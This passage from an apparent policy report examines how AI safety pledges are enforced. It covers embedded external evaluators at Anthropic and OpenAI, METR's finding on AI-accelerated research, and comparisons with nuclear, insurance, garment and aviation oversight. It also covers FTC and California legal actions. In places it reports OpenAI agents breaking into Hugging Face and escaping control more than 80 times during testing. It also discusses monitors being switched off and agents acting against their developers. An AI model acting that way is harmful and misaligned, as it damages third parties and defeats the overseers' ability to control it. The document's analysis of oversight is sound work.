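| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories, which METR can publicly question | Apollo may face requests to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Who decides on publication | METR for its own reports; Anthropic for the lowest tier | Apollo will publish two reports, but needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof for anything it learns from staff |

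#### Google, Meta and xAI

Other companies have also publicly supported embedded evaluators. The open letter links to supportive posts by Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, as well as Amodei and Altman, but to none from Meta.

Google and Meta have given outsiders some access before, when they took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR published the results in 2026 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing further that mattered to its conclusions. xAI did not take part.

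Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House Accord, so they have promised to hire external auditors. None of this amounts to embedding evaluators, because the pilot covered only one month and the Accord doesn't require a company to have auditors work in its offices.

### Where the contracts fall short

Anthropic's contract with METR comes fairly close to meeting the open letter's conditions. METR is a nonprofit that is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, and Anthropic can't veto its findings. The contract falls short most clearly on access to details of model architecture, the internal design of a model. The letter would let Anthropic keep these details out of a published report, but Anthropic also withholds them from METR because it thinks they are especially likely to leak.

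The exclusion could matter for safety. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Some OpenAI researchers have warned that new architectures could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. An evaluator who can't see a model's architecture may still notice that its reasoning has become unreadable, but will find it harder to explain why or to warn that the next model will be worse.

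Anthropic also does less well on variety. It has given deep access to only one organisation, METR, so if METR misses something, no other evaluator has the same access. OpenAI does better, with four evaluators, but all of them are working on alignment and safeguards. Their initial assessments don't cover, for example, how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

OpenAI gives its evaluators less access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Slack messages can help in a similar way, since staff may discuss a problem there for weeks before anyone puts it in a document, and evaluators can only request documents they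 know exist.

The rule about what staff tell Apollo is also restrictive. Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI switched off a monitor for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if it finds proof in the logs or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a false rumour, but it also gives OpenAI influence over whether Apollo can publish some of the facts most likely to embarrass the company.

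Goodfire raises a different problem. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in his AI newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, and its work may be excellent. But helping a company debug its training runs is different from judging whether the company's claims are true, and an organisation that does both may end up evaluating fixes it helped make.

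#### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's pledge of 12 September, because the evaluators don't have anything like employee-level access. He thinks the evaluators are credible and is glad that OpenAI invited them when nobody was forcing it to. But he notes that OpenAI presented the pilot programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. That looks to him like a retreat from a strong promise to a weaker one, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something better.

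OpenAI sees the programme as a beginning. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving evaluators "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. She added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

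As of November, OpenAI hadn't provided the access Altman described. Evaluators needed permission for unapproved conversations and couldn't read Slack, restrictions that would make most employees' jobs difficult. It is harder to say whether OpenAI has broken the pledge, because the company can reply that the first phase was never meant to provide full access. A deadline for giving evaluators full access and a list of the systems covered would have settled the question. It was similarly hard to tell whether OpenAI had broken its promise of computing power for safety research.

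The lack of standards isn't a very good excuse. When OpenAI signed, the open letter had been public for two months and Anthropic had already agreed to broader access. OpenAI could have used either as a model, though it may have had good reasons to start more cautiously, such as a recent leak investigation.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports shows what outside validation can add. Anthropic publishes these reports to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are. One question is how much AI is speeding up AI development, since a large speed-up would leave less time to check that each new model is safe.

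METR hadn't always accepted Anthropic's answers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the relevant part of the February report and found that its conclusion wasn't adequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

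The August report concerned a threshold that, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic would cross when AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Anthropic reported in August that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold.

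In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

#### The evidence

METR's staff spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying internal data and interviewing employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, including three that were better than any available to the public, and information about how Anthropic trains its AI.

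With these extra models included, METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It would have been easier to argue that the pace hadn't changed using only the public models. METR's overall best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

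METR checked whether something other than AI had caused the faster progress. It was confident that Anthropic hadn't begun increasing its training compute at a faster rate. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez they couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

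The estimates have weaknesses. Benchmarks measure well-specified tasks, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work. METR's staff also disagreed about some of the findings. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but that figure came from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR's objections to the February survey are a good reason not to rely on it.

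The best estimate, a speed-up of two, is for October, but the dispute is about models from July. AI's contribution was growing over that period, so the speed-up in July may have been smaller. That uncertainty fits METR's cautious wording. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

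#### What the public report left out

METR also read a private version of the August report, which was less confident than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, compares the two. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

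The public statement may have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic meant 1.2, well below the threshold, or 1.97, almost at it. Only someone who had seen both versions could point out the difference. An auditor who just checked whether the public sentence was true might have passed it.

#### What METR couldn't publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's reports, but METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It did so in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report also includes a table of the important evidence METR could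 and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but was still weighing it. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company would soon publish its own analysis.

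His safety argument is reasonable. If the report explained how to double the speed of AI research, publishing it in full could worsen the danger it described. But Anthropic would also want to hide the same material for purely commercial reasons, and readers can't tell which reason explains which redaction. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even experts who saw it might disagree about what it meant. Most readers now have to trust METR on this question instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a particular answer, but they still can't check the answer themselves.

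Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic redact anything or veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had little confidential information to reveal. The November assessment drew on far more sensitive material, and the public saw much less of the evidence behind it. Deeper access probably makes an evaluator's conclusions more reliable but harder for anyone else to verify.

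McCandlish described the November work as separate from the embedding programme, so it didn't test the new contract. Under that contract, Anthropic can redact only narrow categories such as customer data, privileged information and, according to CNA, certain details of model architecture. Much of what drives the speed-up may fall outside these categories. If METR's first reports as an embedded evaluator contain noticeably more evidence than this one, the new terms will have made a difference.

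### METR's work at OpenAI and the dismissals

OpenAI had let evaluators into its offices before it signed the November agreements. After the attack on Hugging Face, it allowed METR staff and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who was working for METR, to spend six days there studying how its models had behaved. METR published a detailed report in late August, based on what OpenAI had given it access to. According to Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, METR revealed the scale of the incident.

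Six days is a short time to study an incident involving a swarm of agents, and investigators who depend on the company's records can't be sure they have seen all the relevant ones. Still, the public got an account that OpenAI hadn't written alone. OpenAI later ran a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

The working relationship then became part of a dispute over three dismissals. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security team called in Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security officers saw that some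 of the three had set their messages to this person to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

OpenAI maintains that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. The leaders denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising safety concerns, and repeated that they were committed to embedding outside assessors.

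The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denied leaking intellectual property, and according to the open letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three had pushed for more cooperation on safety across the industry. Korbak believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

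Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether the researchers mishandled information. Disappearing messages could be a sign that someone was hiding a leak, but many people use them routinely. OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information it thinks the researchers mishandled. It may have a legitimate reason, since describing a leaked secret could spread it further, but outsiders can't check its account without knowing what the information was.

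The dismissals could make embedded evaluation harder whichever account is true, because evaluators can't look into problems they never hear about. Employees who learn that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders will probably be more careful around evaluators, especially if they don't know which conversations led to the dismissals. Wang warned that staff would conclude they could be next if they worked closely with outside safety groups.

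OpenAI's list of approved contacts has some value because employees on it have permission to talk to Apollo and can point to that permission later. But it does little for a worried employee who isn't on it, because they would have to tell the company before having a substantive conversation with Apollo. A list that named whole teams, with written rules about what they could share, would protect trade secrets without exposing each person who wanted to talk.

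### Can evaluators stay independent?

By refusing payment, METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, the one that led Gujarat's auditors to report false readings. But it still depends on the companies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies have given METR access and tokens (credit for using their models), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. METR may be able to replace the tokens, but if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR couldn't get the same information anywhere else.

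An evaluator might lose its place inside a company if it publishes a problem that would delay the company's next model. It would then also lose the chance to catch later and perhaps worse problems, so a conscientious evaluator could convince itself that softening the report is better for safety. This pressure might be harder to resist than an offer of money, because giving in wouldn't feel corrupt.

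So far METR has criticised Anthropic without losing access. In May it found the February report inadequate, and Anthropic then gave it 11 weeks with internal data and desks for six of its staff. In November it questioned Anthropic's claim about the threshold while the company was preparing to go public. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence but left the conclusion in.

This is real evidence of independence, but harder tests are possible. Amodei had already argued that the industry should slow down, and a finding that AI was accelerating AI research supported his case. A report that Anthropic had hidden an accident or skipped a promised test would be much less welcome. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because the public hears from evaluators who accept a company's terms and keep its trust, and may never learn about one that refused the terms or was not invited because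 of its reputation for harshness.

Having several evaluators would help because one might publish what another had left out, and a pattern of disagreement would be informative. But a company with four evaluators could drop the toughest and still claim to have embedded evaluators, whereas dropping its only one would look terrible. The best protection is probably to have an outside body choose the evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and fix the length of their stay in advance.

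Without such a body, companies could at least promise to announce when they end an evaluator's access and let the evaluator publish its own account of why. A company that never dropped an evaluator for bad reasons would lose little by promising this. Embedded evaluators would still have no right to information and could only ask for it. A court can order a company to hand over documents, and California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents.

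## What happens when a check finds a failure

An engineer who finds a corroded tank can't make the depot owner replace it. The owner may fix the tank as soon as they hear about it. If they don't, other owners may complain in private, a newspaper may print the engineer's report, the trade association may expel the depot, or the insurer may raise the depot's premium. A customer whose contract requires monthly inspections could sue, and so could a government lawyer if the owner has told the public that the tanks were sound.

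A sanction is any loss that follows a broken promise, and together the sanctions make up L, the loss in the compliance condition. Each sanction depends on different people knowing about the failure. Private correction needs only an honest engineer and an owner who wants to hear bad news, while bad publicity requires somebody to publish the finding.

### Peer pressure in the nuclear industry

American nuclear power companies have relied mainly on private pressure since 1979. That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident influenced the companies' decision to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. This was in their own interest, because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them.

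Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since. According to INPO's own account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, it has 22 members, a staff of about 375 and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues.

#### From inspection to sanction

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes teams of 15 to 20 people, some from other power companies. They watch operators handle emergencies in a simulator and examine maintenance, engineering, radiation protection and the plant's attitude to safety. INPO writes its standards with the industry's help, but they often go beyond what federal rules require.

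When the team finds a large enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement", as an INPO executive explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). The company then commits to specific corrections, and INPO later checks whether they worked.

The plant also gets a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin). According to the 2007 report, the team gives this rating privately to the company's chief executive. Chief executives must also attend a meeting where they discuss INPO's plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). An executive with a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses an accident there could ruin. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at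 his company's nuclear plant, but knew less about some of its coal-fired units.

If a company still doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive can go to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO had not done this as of 2007, but it expected that a suspended company would have a harder time getting insurance.

A poor INPO evaluation can cost a company money even if no accident follows and the public never hears about it. Many INPO members insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns collectively. They have told INPO to let this insurer read its evaluation reports, and the results affect what they pay.

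The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, is a stronger threat because it can fine a company or shut down a reactor. INPO's evaluations are separate from the NRC's inspections, but if INPO learns that a company has broken a federal rule and failed to report it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

Private pressure seems to have worked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania only after the regulator had made inaction extremely expensive. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the company to fix the problem. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left.

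#### Did INPO make plants safer?

The industry's record has improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, INPO reported, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels. At the end of 2024 performance was still close to its best ever, although emergency shutdowns had risen in late 2023 and early 2024.

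It is hard to tell how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every American operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the difference-in-differences method that researchers used on Responsible Care can't work here. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained decades of experience, and some troublesome plants closed. Deregulation of electricity markets gave many owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. Any of these could have produced much of the improvement. The figures showing the improvement also come from INPO itself.

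*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects. In the model, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This supports the idea that INPO could have this effect, but the result depends on the model's assumptions about how plants would have behaved without INPO.

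People who know the industry well think INPO matters. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and made today's safety levels possible. His opinion carries some weight because he can compare the two sets of inspections. But he has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections, so he has a reason to praise INPO.

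INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The damage had developed over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC inspected the plant. INPO later called the case a defining moment for the industry and asked every plant to discuss it with its managers and examine its own attitude to safety.

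Nuclear companies also save money by avoiding some kinds of failure. Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Chemical companies had a similar reason to prevent explosions. INPO's advice may work well partly because its members profit from taking it.

#### Could AI companies copy it?

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew on case histories and incident statistics from aviation and nuclear power, and concluded that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important role in governing advanced AI. AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's motive for such initiatives, since one company's disaster could bring harsh rules for the whole industry.

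But most American power companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other how they ran their plants. An AI company that let a rival's engineers inspect its training methods could lose its main advantage. AI developers also don't need a licence that a regulator can suspend, and they don't share an insurer that reads their inspection reports. Copying the meetings and ratings without the licensing and shared insurance would leave out much of what made them hard to ignore.

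INPO is having trouble recruiting a new generation of companies. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join, and many are years from producing electricity. Still, a newcomer can free-ride on the industry's good reputation without submitting to INPO's inspections. If the NRC cuts its own inspections because it trusts INPO, it will weaken one of the threats that persuade companies to listen to INPO.

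INPO keeps its plant reports confidential because it believes staff would be less frank if outsiders could use the reports against them. So although INPO checks each company from the outside, it tells the public little about which ones are failing.

### Insurance as a sanction

An insurer can make a company pay for carelessness before an accident happens. Suppose the depot pays $200,000 a year for insurance, and its insurer raises that by 50% after a bad inspection. The owner immediately starts paying an extra $100,000 a year, and can end the increase by repairing the tanks. A 1% chance each year of a $10 million lawsuit costs the same on average, but the owner might ignore it because it feels remote or because the depot would go bankrupt before paying the full amount.

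Insurance can also make companies more careless because the insurer pays for part of the damage, a problem called moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for this carelessness. The insurer can make companies pay part of each loss, charge riskier companies more, inspect companies, or refuse to cover those that ignore its standards.

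Insurers often fail to do this. Trout cites critics who point to insurers that charge too little to win customers, or that encourage box-ticking and help customers hide information. An insurer competing for AI companies' business could have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors.

Trout thinks insurance works best for catastrophes that harm bystanders, because customers punish a company less reliably for those than for a bad product. He finds that advanced AI fits this description, but expects insurance to help little unless governments intervene. He suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that they might own jointly, and barring them from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. The nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which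 could gain from such a law but didn't fund the research.

Car insurers can set prices using data from millions of past accidents, but an insurer of AI catastrophes would have almost no past cases to learn from. It would have to rely on audits and incident reports, so the case for a higher premium would depend on how reliable those checks were.

### Bangladesh's two safety programmes

After the Rana Plaza collapse in 2013, clothing companies created two programmes to make their suppliers' factories in Bangladesh safer. The programmes did similar work at the same time, but differed in who could punish a clothing company that broke its promises.

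The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a five-year contract between trade unions and more than 200 clothing companies, most of them European. Independent engineers inspected the roughly 1,600 factories it covered, and the Accord published their reports and each factory's progress on repairs. The clothing companies had to help make the repairs affordable and stop buying from any supplier that refused to carry them out.

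Clothing companies joined the Accord voluntarily, but if one ignored these duties, a union could complain to a committee with equal numbers of company and union members. If that failed, the union could take the company to arbitration, in which a private tribunal makes a decision that national courts can enforce.

The unions used this power in 2016, when they brought two cases against global brands that they accused of failing to get suppliers to make repairs in time. Both companies settled, so the tribunal never decided whether they had broken the contract. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at its suppliers' factories. The settlements kept the companies' names secret, so the penalty was financial, with little public embarrassment.

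Most North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, joined the rival Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It had fewer than 30 members and covered several hundred factories. It also inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs. But unions weren't parties to it and couldn't take a retailer to arbitration, so the retailers had much more control over how their own promises were enforced.

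When the first agreements ended in 2018, the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in its first inspections, and the Alliance reported 93%. The gap doesn't show that the Alliance's weaker enforcement worked better, because the Accord covered more than twice as many factories, and the percentages depend on how many hazards the inspectors listed and what each programme counted as fixed. A programme also raises its percentage when it drops a factory that refuses to make repairs.

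No experiment compares the two programmes directly, but Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, ran a randomised trial with the Alliance, reported in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many ignored it. The Alliance began enforcing this rule at a randomly chosen subset of 84 factories and left the rest until later. Enforcement made factories more likely to comply with the law and slightly improved measures of their safety, with no clear harm to wages or employment.

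The trial shows that a company-led programme can change what suppliers do when it checks on them and can take away their orders. The Accord's main advantage was that it could hold its own members to their promises, and the trial doesn't test whether a company-led programme can do the same. For AI, this matters more than changing what suppliers do, because the companies that make the pledges also have to carry them out.

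### Protecting people who report mistakes

Aviation regulators have learned about more mistakes by promising to punish fewer of them. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early because its crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. It hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place about six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

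The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a reporting system soon afterwards. But pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the system to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instrument, flies 500 feet below the assigned altitude and reports the mistake to NASA. NASA's analysts remove the names before sharing what they learn. If the FAA discovers the mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it won't normally fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with a recent record of violations.

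Many American airlines run a second kind of programme with the FAA and their employees' unions. A committee from the three groups reviews each report and decides on a response, such as extra training for the pilot or a clearer checklist. The FAA also lets airlines avoid a fine if they promptly disclose an inadvertent violation and fix its cause.

These reports are good for discovering that a danger exists, but not for measuring how common it is. If reports of altitude mistakes double, pilots may be making more mistakes or may be reporting more of them. It is also hard to say how much the reports have contributed to aviation's excellent safety record, since aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

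Reports don't prevent accidents if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then reviewed years of records, including voluntary reports, and found that helicopters and airliners had frequently come dangerously close there. The information had existed long before the crash, but the authorities hadn't moved the helicopter route.

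### When companies keep promises to police themselves

The EPA has offered companies a similar bargain since the 1990s. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it can get a smaller fine. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) uses this policy to examine when companies follow through on a commitment to police themselves. The study covers American industrial facilities subject to clean-air law from 1993 to 2003.

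Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

Close surveillance helped, but explicit threats didn't. One explanation is that managers who sign up under threat mainly want the threat to go away, and lose interest once it has. Managers who volunteer are more likely to want to improve their facility, and regular inspections keep them from putting the work off. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's summary of the research, Short suggests that activists can also provide some of this surveillance.

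The research doesn't imply that penalties are unnecessary. Inspectors could fine all of these facilities, so even those that faced no explicit threat knew they could be penalized for a bad inspection. Selection effects may also explain part of the difference, since facilities chose whether to commit.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that facilities that committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records. Regulators reduced their scrutiny of self-policing facilities, which makes sense for those with clean records, but a promise would have been a poor reason to inspect the others less.

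This suggests that pledges are a poor way to reform careless companies. The White House Accord sets the same commitments for all six signatories, and if AI companies behave like these facilities, those with the worst records will do the least to meet them.

### Can the law enforce an AI pledge?

A company can't be sued simply for breaking a voluntary commitment, but it can be sued if it used the commitment to mislead people or wrote it into a contract.

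#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing test, a company's claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect the customer's choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

The FTC has often enforced voluntary promises about privacy. For example, it has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to belong to voluntary programmes for protecting Europeans' data. No law required those companies to join, but once they told customers they had, the claim had to be true. The FTC could treat some AI safety pledges the same way.

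The commitment's wording would matter a great deal. If a company states on its website that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, and it has just released one without testing it, the statement is false. "We aim to develop AI responsibly" is too vague to be clearly false. A promise to test all future models falls in between, because the company might have meant it and later changed its mind. The case against the company would be stronger if it went on advertising the promise after breaking it.

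The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A bank that gives an AI system access to its accounts probably cares how well the developer monitors its models, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may not. This requirement suits pledges about catastrophic risk poorly, since many of the possible victims aren't customers. The ban on unfair practices might cover some of these cases, but the FTC would have to show substantial harm to consumers that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere.

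Even a successful case may not cost the company much at first. For a first offence of this kind, the FTC usually gets an order that forbids the company from repeating it, and can seek large fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking it.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An official told ABC News that the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The agency had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, so it wasn't a response to the White House Accord, which companies signed the day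 before the FTC's confirmation (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

In October the FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, citing a source who spoke to Axios, that the FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards as well as some marketing materials. Investigators would need both to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. A subpoena is only a demand for information, and the FTC hadn't said whether it had found any violation when Keith (2026) reported on the investigation on 1 October in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

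#### California's case against OpenAI

California went further on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. His main example is the July attack on Hugging Face.

The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests its models. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning it endangered the wider community. The second claim doesn't depend on any promise, so OpenAI could lose on that claim even if all its public statements were accurate.

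So far the suit consists of allegations, although OpenAI has admitted some of the underlying events.

| Statement | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | OpenAI disclosed this itself |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The complaint cites this as OpenAI's own report to the attorney general |
| OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards | California alleges this |
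| OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive | California alleges this |
| OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance | No court has ruled on this |

The 80 incidents weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK points out. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. That may help OpenAI when a judge considers what it should do now, but it doesn't answer the claim that earlier statements were misleading.

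California is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would together pay at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers, each entity could owe up to $2.5 billion. California also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order to change its practices could matter more for safety than the money, because a court can punish a company for disobeying it.

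Other states have acted. In August, 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida had sued the company and Sam Altman in June, alleging they hid ChatGPT's risks from the public. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The case is mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users, so it may not settle much about pledges on severe risks.

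#### Contracts and new laws

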